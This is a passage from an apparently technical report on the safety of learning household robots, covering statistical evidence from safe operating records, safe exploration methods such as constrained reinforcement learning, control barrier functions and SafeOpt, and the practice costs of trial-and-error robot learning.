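A robot maker could deploy more robots and expand their abilities at the same time, but each change needs its own evidence. A thousand safe table clearings might support putting the same robot in more homes, but not letting it use a knife.

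### Where the prior comes from

The results of these calculations depend heavily on the prior of 0.9, so someone has to justify it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests starting with the proportion of similar systems, built and checked to the same standard, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. An assessor should then lower that figure somewhat to allow for poor data and imperfect comparisons. Household robots with general-purpose arms do not yet have much history to draw on.

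Bishop and colleagues mention two failures: early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, where safety assessments were badly wrong.

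A small chance that a safety assessment is wrong can account for most of the risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of new airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a newly certified model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the assessment was wrong. If the less safe models do fail that often, 100 safe flights reduce the risk to about one in 2,600, and 1,000 safe flights nearly eliminate it. A fault that causes an accident once in 10,000 flights would take many more flights to reveal.

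A prior of 0.9 that a learned policy has no dangerous faults is hard to defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that driving software built on machine learning cannot be expected to be fault-free. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about the control functions of driverless cars, but are more optimistic about simple safety monitors in controlled environments. In a household robot, the prior might suit a small program that cuts motor power above a certain speed, but not the neural network that decides where to put a hot pan.

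Assessors can instead use a prior that the failure rate is very low, though not zero. Suppose an owner is 90% sure that a robot fails at most once in 100,000 tasks. After 1,000 safe tasks, the lowest probability of another 1,000 without a failure is 96.4%, slightly below the 97.4% if the owner were 90% sure that the robot never fails. But for the next 100,000 tasks, the lowest probability can never exceed 37%, however long the robot's safe record becomes. Raising that limit requires other evidence that the failure rate is lower still.

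*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses this kind of prior for systems that contain neural networks. Under its scheme, people monitor the system after it enters service and may relax its restrictions as their confidence grows. This staged permission requires honest estimates of how imperfect the neural network may be.

### Repeated tasks in the same kitchen

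The calculations so far have treated every task as an independent trial. Suppose a robot safely clears 20 items a day for 150 days. If the tasks were independent, these 3,000 successes would rule out failure rates above 0.1%. But if success depends mainly on each day's lighting and clutter, the 20 results from one day may provide little more information than a single result. In the extreme case, there are only 150 independent trials, which can only rule out failures on more than about 2% of days.

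More of the same evidence may not solve this. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) modelled a safety program whose next result could depend on its previous one. When they allowed some doubt that results were independent, the lowest justifiable confidence first rose as safe results accumulated, then fell towards zero. A very long run of safe results may mean only that conditions stayed easy, so it can't rule out a program that fails often in harder ones. Varying the conditions between trials is therefore more useful than extending a run under the same conditions.

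The safe tasks also have to include the same mix of conditions as the robot's future work. Suppose a toddler was in the kitchen for only 30 of a robot's 3,000 safe tasks. Those 30 tasks are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% when a toddler is present, although the upper limit for all 3,000 tasks together is 0.1%. If the toddler is later present for half of the robot's tasks, its overall failure rate could be nearly 5% and still be consistent with its earlier record.

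*CUBICS* (2026) deals with this by estimating a separate failure probability for each situation, which is more informative but much slower. If a robot works in ten distinct situations and its owner wants a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 for each, it needs 2,995 clean trials in every one, or nearly 30,000 in total. A faster solution is to permit unsupervised work only in situations with enough evidence, for example when nobody else is in the kitchen.

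Early trials are particularly likely to miss important situations because they involve few machines. Bishop and colleagues note that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive, and that summer driving is a poor basis for predicting winter driving. Similarly, trials of a household robot on ordinary days might not predict how it would perform at a Christmas dinner with twelve guests, a candle on the table and a dog under it.

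### Learning and software updates

The formulas assume that the robot's failure rate stays the same, but the maker of a learning robot hopes that learning will lower it. Bishop and colleagues say their model applies to frequently updated cars only during the short periods between upgrades. Salako and Muhammad put the same restriction on their results.

A robot that performs 20 tasks a day and receives an update every month completes about 600 tasks with each version. Even if all 600 are safe, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe tasks is 0.5%, so one robot can't show a rate below 1 in 1,000 before the next update. A hundred robots running the same version could complete 60,000 tasks a month, which would lower the limit to 1 in 20,000 if every task were safe. That limit would apply to the average across their homes, and the risk in some homes could be higher.

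If every robot also learns separately in its own home, the maker can no longer treat the hundred machines as copies. Each robot's policy keeps changing, and its results are weaker evidence about the others. These two statistical problems give some support to the lower autonomy limits that Eide and Holt set for robots that learn on site, but they do not determine what those limits should be.

A robot's safe record can remain useful after an update if people have good reason to think the update did no harm. If the update is certain not to make the robot more dangerous, the old record gives, at worst, a pessimistic estimate for the new version. But such certainty is hard to get. If there is a 5% chance that an update introduced a new dangerous fault, the robot that had at least a 97.4% chance of completing its next 1,000 tasks safely is now guaranteed only about a 92.5% chance. That is slightly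 worse than the figure for a robot with only 100 safe tasks and no update.

This burden is smaller if the arm's speed and force are limited by a program that updates can't change. Evidence about those limits then still applies after each update, but evidence about whether the robot recognizes a hot pan may not.

### Missing and misleading records

An unrecorded incident has a larger effect when the gate allows only one incident. If care-home staff record just half of the interventions, a robot that actually needs one intervention per 100 hours will pass the 400-hour gate 41% of the time instead of 9%. Staff may forget to record a small correction, or decide that the resident caused the problem. The gate counts only interventions attributable to the robot's behaviour, so deciding that the resident was the cause can determine whether the robot passes.

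It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary. If a supervisor grabs the robot's arm and nobody gets hurt, the arm might otherwise have hit someone, or it might have stopped by itself. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same problem with automatic braking, where investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Simulation can help, but its results depend on the model of how the people and machines would have behaved.

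A record should also show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They compared assessors who knew which error had occurred with assessors who knew only that there had been an error. This difference did not affect the result as long as the monitor made no errors.

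A single error changed the results greatly. In one case, the monitor made an error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignored the type of error would need roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who considered it would need about 10 trillion. Under weaker assumptions about how good monitors behave, no number of correct decisions was enough.

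A good monitor might make nearly all its rare errors by stopping unnecessarily, so even one missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is not as good as it seemed. Counting both kinds of error together hides this. The exact numbers hold only under the chosen assumptions, and no household robot will make a trillion decisions during a trial. Even so, the trial log should record whether each intervention followed an unnecessary stop, such as for a shadow, or a failure to stop for a real danger, such as a child.

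A failure affects confidence bootstrapping even more strongly. The basic method relies on the belief that the system has no dangerous faults, so it no longer works once such a fault has caused a mishap. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 should alarm everyone. Later, even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents, so assessors need methods that can take them into account. For a household robot, bootstrapping is therefore better suited to assessing the risk of injuries than the risk of dropped cups.

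### Positive trust balance

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) note that developers will have to release driverless cars before they have enough evidence to be confident about rare accidents, because only large-scale use can provide that evidence. But large-scale use is hard to justify without it. Their proposed solution, positive trust balance, combines as much testing as is practicable with rigorous engineering, close monitoring after release and a strong safety culture. The expected level of safety must already be acceptable at release, but developers may reduce the uncertainty around that expectation later.

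They illustrate the uncertainty with a developer that drives 10 million test miles, collects 100 million miles of road data and simulates 10 billion miles. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in the road data, and a simulator built from those data may not include it. One such event might not matter much, but if there are 100 kinds, one of them will occur about every million miles, and the developer will probably have no data on 37 of them. A robot maker faces the same problem with the many odd things people leave in kitchens.

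Koopman and Wagner want developers to investigate near misses after release, because waiting for injuries is slow as well as harmful. To show that its robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 hours, a maker needs about 30,000 hours without an injury. If there are reliably 30 near misses for every injury, 1,000 hours without a near miss would support the same claim. But that ratio may not hold for a new version, which might have fewer near misses but a higher proportion that end in injury, for instance if it moves less often but faster.

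Near misses are worth fixing even when nobody knows how often they lead to contact. If a robot swings a pan past someone's face, its maker shouldn't wait to learn how often the pan hits someone before fixing the problem. Koopman and Wagner also warn developers not to accept low initial quality on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. Positive trust balance depends on a developer's commitment to act on bad news. Outsiders have difficulty measuring that commitment, and a developer can easily abandon it when sales are poor.

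Fixing problems quickly also conflicts with building a long record. If a maker changes the policy after every near miss, each version will have only a short record. But leaving the policy alone to protect the statistics keeps a known fault in people's homes. Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement. The maker should still fix the fault, but return the robot to closer supervision until the new version has a record of its own.

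## Methods for exploring without leaving known safe conditions

A record of safe work can help an owner decide how far to trust a robot with tasks it has already done. But a learning robot also has to try things it has never done. Researchers in safe exploration study how to choose those trials so that the robot is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not keep a robot within known safe conditions, because the robot finds out that an action is bad by taking it. Suppose an arm receives ten commands a second, and the learning program replaces one in 100 with a random command to look for better actions. The arm then makes 360 random movements an hour. If one of them knocks a pan of hot oil off the stove, the program registers a large penalty and makes that movement less likely in future. This is reasonable in a simulator, but not in a kitchen. Tetteh and Fleming (2026)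 note in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* that collisions in driving benchmarks typically carry no penalty until they happen, so the score does not reflect a hazard beforehand.

### A budget for harm

One remedy is to score harm separately from success. The program then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost of harm within a budget. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and usually write it as

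maximize E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *c*ₜ is the cost, *d* is the budget, and E means the average over many attempts. The discount factor γ is slightly below one, so later events count for less. A designer can set several budgets, such as one for contact force and another for spills.

Programs often solve this problem by maximizing the reward minus a weight, λ, times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), a paper on driving, describes the training as a two-sided process in which one part improves the policy and the other adjusts λ to enforce the limit. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how much weight to give cost relative to reward. But λ rises only when the policy exceeds the limit, so the robot may break the limit many times before training is finished.

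Even a finished policy that meets the budget can cause rare, severe accidents. Suppose a bruise counts as 1 unit of harm, a serious burn counts as 100, and the budget is an average of 0.01 per task. A robot that bruises someone once in 100 tasks meets the budget exactly, and so does one that never bruises anyone but seriously burns someone once in 10,000 tasks. At 20 tasks a day, the second robot would seriously burn someone about once every 16 months.

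The designer could raise the cost of a burn to 10,000, so that the budget allows only one burn per million tasks. But the program can estimate the average only from past attempts, which will probably never include an event that rare. Discounting can also understate later harm. If γ is 0.99 and the robot takes ten steps a second, a collision after 30 seconds counts only about 5% as much as one at the start.

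### Filtering each command

A control barrier function limits every command instead of the average result. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, list it among the formal methods for keeping a robot's actions within bounds. The designer chooses a function *B* of the robot's state that is positive or zero when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. A command passes the filter only if

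d*B*/d*t* ≥ −α*B*

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and it may not cross. If the learned policy's command fails the test, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that passes.

Suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 20 centimetres from a person. *B* is the distance in metres minus 0.2, and we can set α to 2 per second. When the hand is half a metre from someone standing still, *B* is 0.3 and the hand may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second. At 25 centimetres, it may approach at only 0.1 metres per second. If the person then leans in at 0.5 metres per second, the hand must back away at 0.4 metres per second or faster. If a wall blocks its retreat, no command will meet this condition.

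The guarantee also depends on a correct model of the arm. In this example, the arm must be able to brake at 1.2 metres per second squared to stay within the decreasing speed limit. If it is carrying a heavy pan and can brake at only 0.5, it needs 36 centimetres to stop from 0.6 metres per second and ends up 14 centimetres from the person. A better filter would account for braking, but it would still need to know the weight of the pan.

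The distance has to be right too. If the filter uses a camera image that is 0.2 seconds old, a hand moving at 0.6 metres per second is already 12 centimetres closer than the image shows. If the hand is holding a knife whose blade extends 25 centimetres, it could stop at the permitted distance and still stab the person. The designer has to change *B* whenever the robot picks up a tool.

### Recovery policies and the way back

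Another approach gives the robot a second policy, called a recovery policy, which is used only to move it out of danger. A program estimates the probability that the next action will lead to an accident. If the estimate is below a chosen limit, the learned policy stays in control. Otherwise the recovery policy takes over and, for example, pulls the arm back and puts down whatever it is holding.

The program that estimates risk needs examples to learn to recognize when an accident is approaching. Engineers can produce some in a simulator or with padded dummies, but these may not resemble what happens in a home. The recovery policy also has to take over early enough to prevent the accident. A wheeled robot five centimetres from the top of a staircase can reverse, but once its front wheels are over the edge, it probably can't. Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover as a separate part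 of safety because physical actions are typically irreversible.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) allows the robot to sample only states that it can safely reach and safely return from. This rule is sensible for driving around a house, but it would be too strict for many kitchen tasks, such as pouring a cup of tea, which a robot can't undo. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) point out in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that if a robot must be able to recover from every state it visits, a workable safe policy does not always exist.

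### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying a simpler problem in which no trial changes the conditions for the next. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, is the closest mathematical counterpart of staged autonomy. It starts by testing a few options already known to be safe, and adds new ones only when the measurements, combined with a limit on how much safety can differ between similar options, show that they are safe too.

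Suppose testers measure how hard a robot arm hits a padded dummy. At 0.2 metres per second, the force is at least 60 newtons below the limit, even allowing for measurement error. The testers know that force rises by at most 300 newtons for each extra metre per second. Moving 0.2 metres per second faster can therefore add at most 60 newtons, so the testers may try any speed up to 0.4 metres per second.

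They then repeat the calculation with each new measurement. If the force actually rises by 150 newtons per metre per second, the tests might go like this:

| Speed tested (m/s) | Force is at least this far below the limit | Highest speed now permitted (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 newtons | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 30 newtons | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 15 newtons | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 7.5 newtons | 0.575 |

The arm would reach its force limit at 0.6 metres per second, and each test halves the remaining gap to that speed. The testers don't know what that speed is, but their steps automatically get smaller as they approach it.

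In SafeOpt's general rule, an option *x*′ joins the safe set if there is an option *x* already in the set for which

ℓ(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

Here ℓ(*x*) is a cautious estimate of how well *x* performs, *d* is the distance between the two options and *h* is the lowest acceptable performance. *L* is the smoothness limit, or Lipschitz constant, which was 300 in the example. The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses past results to predict each option's result, with a range of uncertainty around the prediction. SafeOpt uses the lower end of that range as ℓ(*x*).

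SafeOpt also chooses which safe option to test next. It picks the one it is most uncertain about from among those that might be the best and those whose results might let it add more options to the safe set. A robot working towards the 400-hour gate in LEA has no comparable rule, and might spend nearly all its hours on easy tasks that reveal little about harder ones.

Sui and colleagues describe a run of SafeOpt as a series of stages. The safe set stays the same until there is enough evidence to enlarge it. They proved that, if their assumptions hold, the probability of testing any unsafe option during the run is no higher than a limit the designer chooses, such as 1%. They also proved that the algorithm eventually finds an option close to the best one it can safely reach.

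This guarantee is stronger than a budget for average harm, but the original algorithm has no form of demotion. It never removes an option from its safe set, because the proof assumes that the relationship between options and results stays the same. If a worn gearbox made the arm jerk, the algorithm would still classify as safe every speed it had already approved.

### Tuning a drone without crashing it

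In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune a small four-rotor drone. The program adjusted two numbers in the controller that determined how strongly the drone responded to its position and speed. There were 10,000 possible combinations, including some the researchers knew would cause crashes. With the starting combination, the drone was stable but flew poorly.

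In each trial, the drone moved one metre sideways and the program scored the next five seconds. The researchers treated a combination as unsafe if it performed much worse than the starting one. The program first tested combinations close to the start, then spread out across the safe region, and finally concentrated on the most promising area. After 30 trials it had found a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly, and no trial had fallen below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which also uses a Gaussian process but has no safe set, would have begun with an unstable controller.

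This is good evidence that the method can work on a physical machine. It is weaker evidence about how often the method fails, since even 30 independent trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 10%. The researchers also needed an overhead camera system, which most homes don't have, to measure the drone's movements.

In a later experiment, the wrong measure of safety led the program to unsafe settings. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, used a different controller and at first defined safety only by how closely the drone followed its target position. The program moved towards more aggressive settings, which made the drone overreact to errors in its measurements. The researchers stopped after the first serious crash.

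They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation, because rapid rotation was a sign that it was becoming unstable. With both limits in place, the program stopped exploring before breaking either. A household robot could make the same mistake as the first version. A limit on contact force won't stop it from handing someone a scalding cup, and more trials won't help unless something measures the temperature.

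The same researchers increased the drone's speed in a way that resembles staged autonomy. The drone first learned to fly a circle of one-metre radius at one metre per second. The program used those results to predict which settings would be safe at slightly higher speeds, and the researchers chose the highest speed that had a safe setting. They reached 1.8 metres per second without breaking the limits. Any higher speed would have made the drone stray too far from the circle.

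Going from 1 to 1.8 metres per second more than triples the sideways acceleration needed to stay on such a circle. The settings that worked best at the lower speed became unsafe at higher speeds, so the program had to switch to gentler ones. Permission to go faster therefore has to cover the speed and the controller settings together. The owner of a household robot with a good record at walking pace can't safely raise its speed limit without also checking its controller settings.

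The modified algorithm also allows a limited form of demotion. It recalculates the safe set after every trial, so a bad result can remove options that were in the set before. But the starting set always remains, even if later evidence suggests that it is unsafe.

### Where the smoothness limit comes from

The speed example relies on the figure of 300 newtons per metre per second. Testers might calculate it from a simple model in which a moving mass *m* hits a spring of stiffness *k*. The peak force is then

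*F* = *v*√(*km*)

where *v* is the speed. For a moving mass of 3 kilograms and a stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre, the force rises by 300 newtons for each metre per second. If the limit is 120 newtons, the arm reaches it at exactly 0.4 metres per second.

If the arm picks up a 2-kilogram kettle, the impact force instead rises by about 387 newtons for each metre per second of speed. At 0.4 metres per second the arm would hit with 155 newtons, well over the limit, even though the earlier measurements and calculation were correct. A new tool or limb can invalidate both the measured margin and the smoothness limit that testers use to extend it.

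Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens when SafeOpt's assumptions are wrong. They found that all the implementations they knew of used a shortcut to set the range of uncertainty, because the theoretical formula was often too cautious. A typical shortcut was to use two standard deviations on either side of the prediction, as in the drone experiments. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated problem with each of three methods:

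| How the program set the range of uncertainty | Runs that broke the safety limit |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Newer formula, with the correct bound on the function's complexity | 0 |
| Newer formula, with a bound that was too low | 1,338 |

The newer formula was supposed to allow failures in at most 1% of runs, but with the wrong bound more than 13% failed. These figures come from one artificial function, so they don't measure how often a drone would crash, but they show that a program can lose its guarantee without any obvious sign.

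The bound on complexity is a technical quantity called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no practical way to work it out from what engineers normally know about a machine. They therefore proposed a version of SafeOpt that decides what is safe using only the smoothness limit and the largest possible measurement error. If *y* is a measured result and *E* is the largest error, a new option is safe when

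*y* − *E* − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

If both limits are correct, this version never tests an unsafe option. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose informative tests, but a bad prediction can only waste time. This is a good principle for staged autonomy generally, because a robot can use an unreliable learned model to choose what to practise while simpler rules limit what it may try. However, Fiedler and colleagues could not prove that their version would always explore well, although it did in their simulations.

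Someone still has to supply the smoothness limit. Testers can't safely discover it by trying lots of speeds, because they need the limit to know which speeds are safe. A very high limit would be cautious, but *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that a worst-case limit set in advance is typically so large that the safe set can't grow. If the testers in the speed example used 3,000 newtons per metre per second instead of 300, their first test would permit only 0.22 metres per second. They would need 14 tests, instead of one, before they could try 0.4 metres per second.

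### Safe regions that a robot cannot reach

Suppose the arm shakes badly and exceeds the force limit at 0.5 metres per second, but runs smoothly and stays within the limit at 0.6. SafeOpt will never reach 0.6, however many tests it makes at lower speeds.

This follows from the smoothness limit. Since 0.5 metres per second is unsafe, the margin at 0.4 can be at most 30 newtons; otherwise force would have to rise faster than the limit allows. Approving 0.6 would require a margin of at least 60 newtons at 0.4. The same problem arises at every speed below 0.5, because a test can never support a jump across an unsafe gap. If the testers can also adjust another setting, such as joint stiffness, they may find a safe path around the gap.

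Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt's result with the best option that an algorithm could reach from the starting set without leaving known safe conditions, rather than the best option overall. Safe options can also be out of reach because measurements aren't accurate enough to prove that the next small step is safe.

Many changes to a household robot's abilities are abrupt, unlike a small increase in speed. An empty gripper and a gripper holding a knife are not close on any obvious scale, so no smoothness limit connects them. The robot's makers would have to establish a new safe starting point by other means, such as tests on dummies with the blade in a guard, and then let the robot explore from there.

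A robot may also have no known safe option. In that case, Berkenkamp and colleagues have the algorithm stop and request help from an expert. This works for tuning a drone in a laboratory, where an expert is nearby and the drone can wait. A robot halfway through lifting a pan of boiling water also needs a safe way to wait for that help.

The methods also get harder to use as settings are added, because the combinations multiply as they do with extra joints. Berkenkamp and colleagues considered their algorithm mostly suitable for problems with few settings. It could help choose a robot's maximum speed or grip force, but not the billions of numbers inside a large neural network.

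### Robot foundation models

Researchers have begun to apply budgets for harm to vision-language-action models, which are robot foundation models that turn images and instructions into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes one such method, SafeVLA. Its developers define what counts as unsafe, then deliberately provoke unsafe behaviour, because a model can't learn to avoid a hazard that never appears in its training. They turn this behaviour into costs and train the model to complete tasks within limits on those costs.

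*SafeDojo* (2026) moves dangerous practice into a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. The robot can then learn from simulated collisions without hurting anyone. But if the world model wrongly predicts that a kettle will stay upright, the robot may learn that a dangerous movement is safe.

*SafeDojo* counts an attempt as a "safe success" only if the robot finishes the task without any collision cost. This is a better measure than collisions alone, because a robot can avoid collisions by not moving. Tetteh and Fleming warn that scoring the total cost of each attempt can favour policies that make little progress.

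Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to supply additional safety scores during constrained learning. In simulated driving, on a benchmark with dense traffic and a large map, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. This is a substantial improvement, but the remaining rate would be unacceptable for any machine near people.

They also tested whether the scores helped the program anticipate collisions. On a separate benchmark, they found no evidence that the scores did, and the scores had almost no effect on λ. *VLM-SAFE* also uses a vision-language model to judge danger, on the grounds that a simple limit on cost ignores much of the driving context. The argument is reasonable, but a robot's ability to describe a dangerous scene doesn't show that it will notice the danger in time.

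*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends SafeOpt's approach to environments where the same action can have different results, and to objects the robot has not met before. It treats a state as safe only if a pessimistic estimate of the danger stays below a threshold. It uses the Gaussian process, rather than an explicit smoothness limit, to estimate how far past results apply to new states. This makes the method easier to apply, but its safety depends on the kind of uncertainty estimate that failed in many of Fiedler and colleagues' simulations.

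Combining several of these methods may be the most practical approach for a household robot with a foundation model. Training with costs can make dangerous commands less common, and a filter can block many of the rest. Engineers can then use SafeOpt to raise a few outer limits, such as speed and force, without exploring every possible behaviour of the model. Feng and colleagues recommend a similar combination of checks on a robot's plans and safeguards in its hardware. Engineers still need to run physical tests each time they widen the limits, and if a robot needs thousands of attempts to learn a task, people will have to reset the room and repair the arm in between.

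## What trial-and-error learning costs a physical robot

A robot that learns by practising on real objects has to fail many times, and each failure takes time, wears its parts and may break something. Since 2016, researchers have cut the practice needed for some tasks from months to hours, mostly by giving the robot a better start and having a person correct it. With so little practice, the robot encounters very few of the rare situations in which it could hurt someone.

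### One attempt at a time

Suppose a household robot is learning to put cups on a shelf. The policy moves the arm for one attempt, and a sensor, a program or a person decides whether it worked. Someone then puts the cup back on the table, a step called a reset. The learning program uses the result to adjust the policy, sometimes after every movement and sometimes after hundreds of attempts.

If each attempt takes 30 seconds and the next starts immediately, one robot can make 2,880 attempts in 24 hours, and three million attempts would take 1,042 days. If a person needs a minute to reset the table after each attempt, the robot can make only 960 attempts in 24 hours, or 320 in an eight-hour shift. At one shift a day, three million attempts would take more than 25 years.

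Using more robots shortens the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total wear or the number of accidents. A gripper that closes 2,880 times a day closes more than a million times a year. If one attempt in 10,000 breaks a cup, three million attempts break about 300 cups, however many robots share the work. A laboratory can replace 300 cups, but the same accident rate would be unacceptable if each accident burned someone.

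### Two months of grasping

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a setup that needed almost no human resets. Over two months at Google, between 6 and 14 robot arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick household and office objects out of metal bins. The bins had sloping sides to stop objects from getting wedged in the corners. People only switched the robots on and changed the objects.

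The robots also checked for themselves whether each grasp had worked. If the fingers stopped more than a centimetre apart, they were probably holding something. This test missed thin objects, so each robot also photographed the bin, dropped whatever it was holding and compared a second photograph with the first.

At first the arms moved at random, and 10% to 30% of their grasps succeeded. By the end about 70% did, even though the program still made one decision in ten at random. In tests with new objects the robots failed on 10% to 20% of attempts, compared with about a third to a half for a hand-designed system. They needed most of the data to reach that failure rate. A network trained on the first eighth of the attempts failed on 52.5% of its first ten grasps from a full bin, one trained on half the attempts failed on 25%, and the final one failed on 10%.

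If ten robots were running on average, each made about 1,300 attempts a day, or one every 65 seconds. About half of the attempts were random, so the robots failed at least 280,000 grasps. These failures did little harm because the robots were handling small objects over a bin, but the same number with full teacups would have done serious damage.

### Twenty minutes of walking

In *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022), a four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes without any demonstrations. It moved at random for the first minute. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily, after ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance, and after 15 it walked more cautiously and stayed upright. The researchers trained it four times on foam tiles, and also on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

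The robot needed so little practice partly because the program learned more from each movement. The robot moved 20 times a second, and between movements the program made 20 revisions to its estimates of which actions were good, while a standard program makes one.

The robot already had a policy from earlier work for getting back on its feet, and the researchers had tuned its controller in simulation. They had also limited each joint to a narrow range around a standing pose. A simulated robot without these limits made no progress, which supports the claim that restricting a body helps it learn. But the limits stayed in place throughout, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of relaxing them later.

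The robot had a protective shell. Each attempt ended when it tilted more than 30 degrees, and a person lifted it back if it left the training area. This is manageable with a small robot dog, but a heavy humanoid that fell as often would endanger the person picking it up.

### Practice with a teacher

Robot arms can learn more delicate tasks if a person helps. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL. A person first operates the arm by remote control for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure, which are used to train a program to recognize success. The person then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and watches the robot practise. If the arm gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from, the person takes over with a special mouse. The robot learns from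 these corrections as well as from its own attempts.

The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. Each policy then succeeded in all 100 of its tests, although 100 successes can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%. Policies trained only to imitate people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average.

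Luo and colleagues also trained robots on three of the tasks without demonstrations or corrections, and the success rate was zero on all three. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48% for the memory card task, zero for fitting a car dashboard and 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Corrections therefore made a very large difference to the first two tasks but none to the third.

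Researchers still use human help to train robots. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), training on each of five tasks starts with 20 demonstrations and continues with human corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes earlier methods of this kind for making the robot learn the whole task by trial and error. A robot that can already carry a plug to the socket may need to practise only the last few centimetres, which would save many attempts.

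### Learning on the job

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used trial and error to improve a robot foundation model at the American company Physical Intelligence. The model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. For each new task, the researchers gave it more demonstrations, let it attempt the task, and retrained it on the results, including the failures.

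A second network learned to predict how long the robot still needed to finish the task. The program used these predictions to label each action by whether it had improved the robot's prospects, then trained the policy on all the actions and their labels. When the robot went back to work, the program set the policy to generate actions with the "positive" label.

To improve at folding T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised for two rounds of 300 attempts, spread over four machines, with no human corrections. They then folded about 50% more garments per hour, with a success rate above 90%. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round consisted of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human interventions. If every attempt used the full ten minutes allowed, one round would take 160 hours of robot time. The robots assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round than at the start, but after the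 second they assembled about twice as many as at the start. The results after the first round would have been a good reason to reduce the robots' autonomy, but stopping the training then would have prevented the later improvement.

On the hardest tasks, practice roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was about 90% or higher on every task except folding varied laundry. The robots made espresso for 13 hours in one run and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. This is a big advance, but a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would still fail about once a day in a household that orders ten drinks a day. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every 100 days. *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)* (Stefik, 2024) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's rule that robots need at least ten years to get from a laboratory demonstration to 99.9% reliability,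 and ten more for each additional nine. The rule generalizes from earlier robots, and newer learning methods may take less time.

The later experiments needed fewer attempts partly because their robots had more to start with:

| Experiment | What the robot had at the start | What people did during training |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | No demonstrations | Switched robots on, changed objects |
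| Smith and colleagues | A policy for getting up, settings tuned in simulation | Lifted the robot back into the training area |
| Luo and colleagues | A pretrained vision network, usually 20 to 30 demonstrations | Corrected most tasks, reset some by hand |
| Amin and colleagues | A foundation model and demonstrations of the task | Labelled results, reset scenes, corrected some attempts |

People had to perform 10,000 hours of demonstrations, which would be 1.2 million demonstrations if each lasted 30 seconds. Saying that robots now learn from 600 attempts what once took 800,000 would therefore be misleading, because the 600 attempts don't include those demonstrations.

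### Damage and rare hazards

Trial and error works well only if the robot can try again. Luo and colleagues made repeated attempts easier by counting a memory card as inserted when it was fully in its slot but before the lock closed. Many household mistakes can't be undone between attempts. A robot can't practise on the same egg after breaking it, and a person's burned hand won't heal in 30 seconds.

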